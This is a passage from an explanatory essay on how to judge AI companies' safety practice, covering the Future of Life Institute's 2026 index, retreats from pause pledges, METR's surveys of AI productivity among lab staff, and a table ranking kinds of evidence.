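The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also sent companies a questionnaire. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies based on questionnaire answers and public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+. The five companies that answered took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering was also one of the index's 37 indicators, and the answers are self-reports.

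The institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. A company can also relax a rule shortly before it would apply, then truthfully report that it has never broken one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

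### Surveys of lab staff

Anthropic's system cards use surveys of its own employees about how much AI helps them with their work as evidence about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. In a report on its own, larger survey, METR (2026) notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the card for Mythos relied on a Slack poll of 130 people.

If 9 of 18 randomly chosen employees answer yes to a question, the true share among all staff could plausibly be from 26% to 74%. If 65 of 130 do, the range narrows to about 41% to 59%. Neither range accounts for bias in who chose to answer, or for employees making errors in the same direction, as most participants did in the first METR trial.

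METR surveyed 349 technical workers at various organizations about their gains from AI between February and April 2026. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their gains in 2025. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

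METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI speeds up their work because they imagine doing all their current tasks by hand, including some they would never have attempted without AI. In a risk assessment, this mistake is fairly safe, since it makes a model look more powerful than it is. Employees asked whether a launch was safe could make the more dangerous mistake of overstating its safety if they worry that a manager will recognize their answers or that bad news will lower the value of their shares.

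Few anonymous surveys of frontier lab staff about safety seem to be public, so outsiders have to guess at staff opinion from resignations, leaks and open letters. METR wants better productivity surveys inside the major AI companies, and similar surveys could cover safety. The most useful questions would be about things people have seen, such as how many severe faults were open at the last launch, how many were still open a month later, and whether anyone asked for a delay. METR advises companies to ask managers about productivity because managers may judge it better than the people they manage. For safety, companies would do better to ask both groups and compare the answers, since some product managers assume another team has already checked.

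### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks the evidence by how well it can settle what people at a company did about a known problem.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete internal records, with a chance to question staff | Who knew what, when, and what they decided | Companies rarely allow it |
| 2 | Automatic logs and fix rates | How often people act on a given kind of fault | Reasons are missing |
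| 3 | Selected internal messages, as in court filings | That someone gave a particular warning | One side chose them |
| 4 | Specific accounts from several insiders | That an event probably happened | Hindsight, and who agrees to talk |
| 5 | Company postmortems and system cards | What the company admits | What it leaves out |
| 6 | Controlled experiments | Whether an instruction or a tool changes behavior | Small tasks outside the labs |
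| 7 | Interviews and surveys across many companies | Which obstacles exist and how people explain them | Poor guide to how common they are |
| 8 | Scores based on published commitments | What a company has disclosed | Silence looks like failure |
| 9 | General statements about culture or values | What the speaker believes, if sincere | Almost impossible to check |

This ranking of evidence would change for a different question. Controlled experiments would rank first for testing whether a reminder causes programmers to write safer code. Interviews would rank higher than they do here for learning why engineers ignore a warning, because a log records only that they ignored it.

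A statement that damages the speaker also deserves more weight than similar statements that don't. For this reason, OpenAI's admission that its responders let the June test continue is credible even though it comes from a company report.
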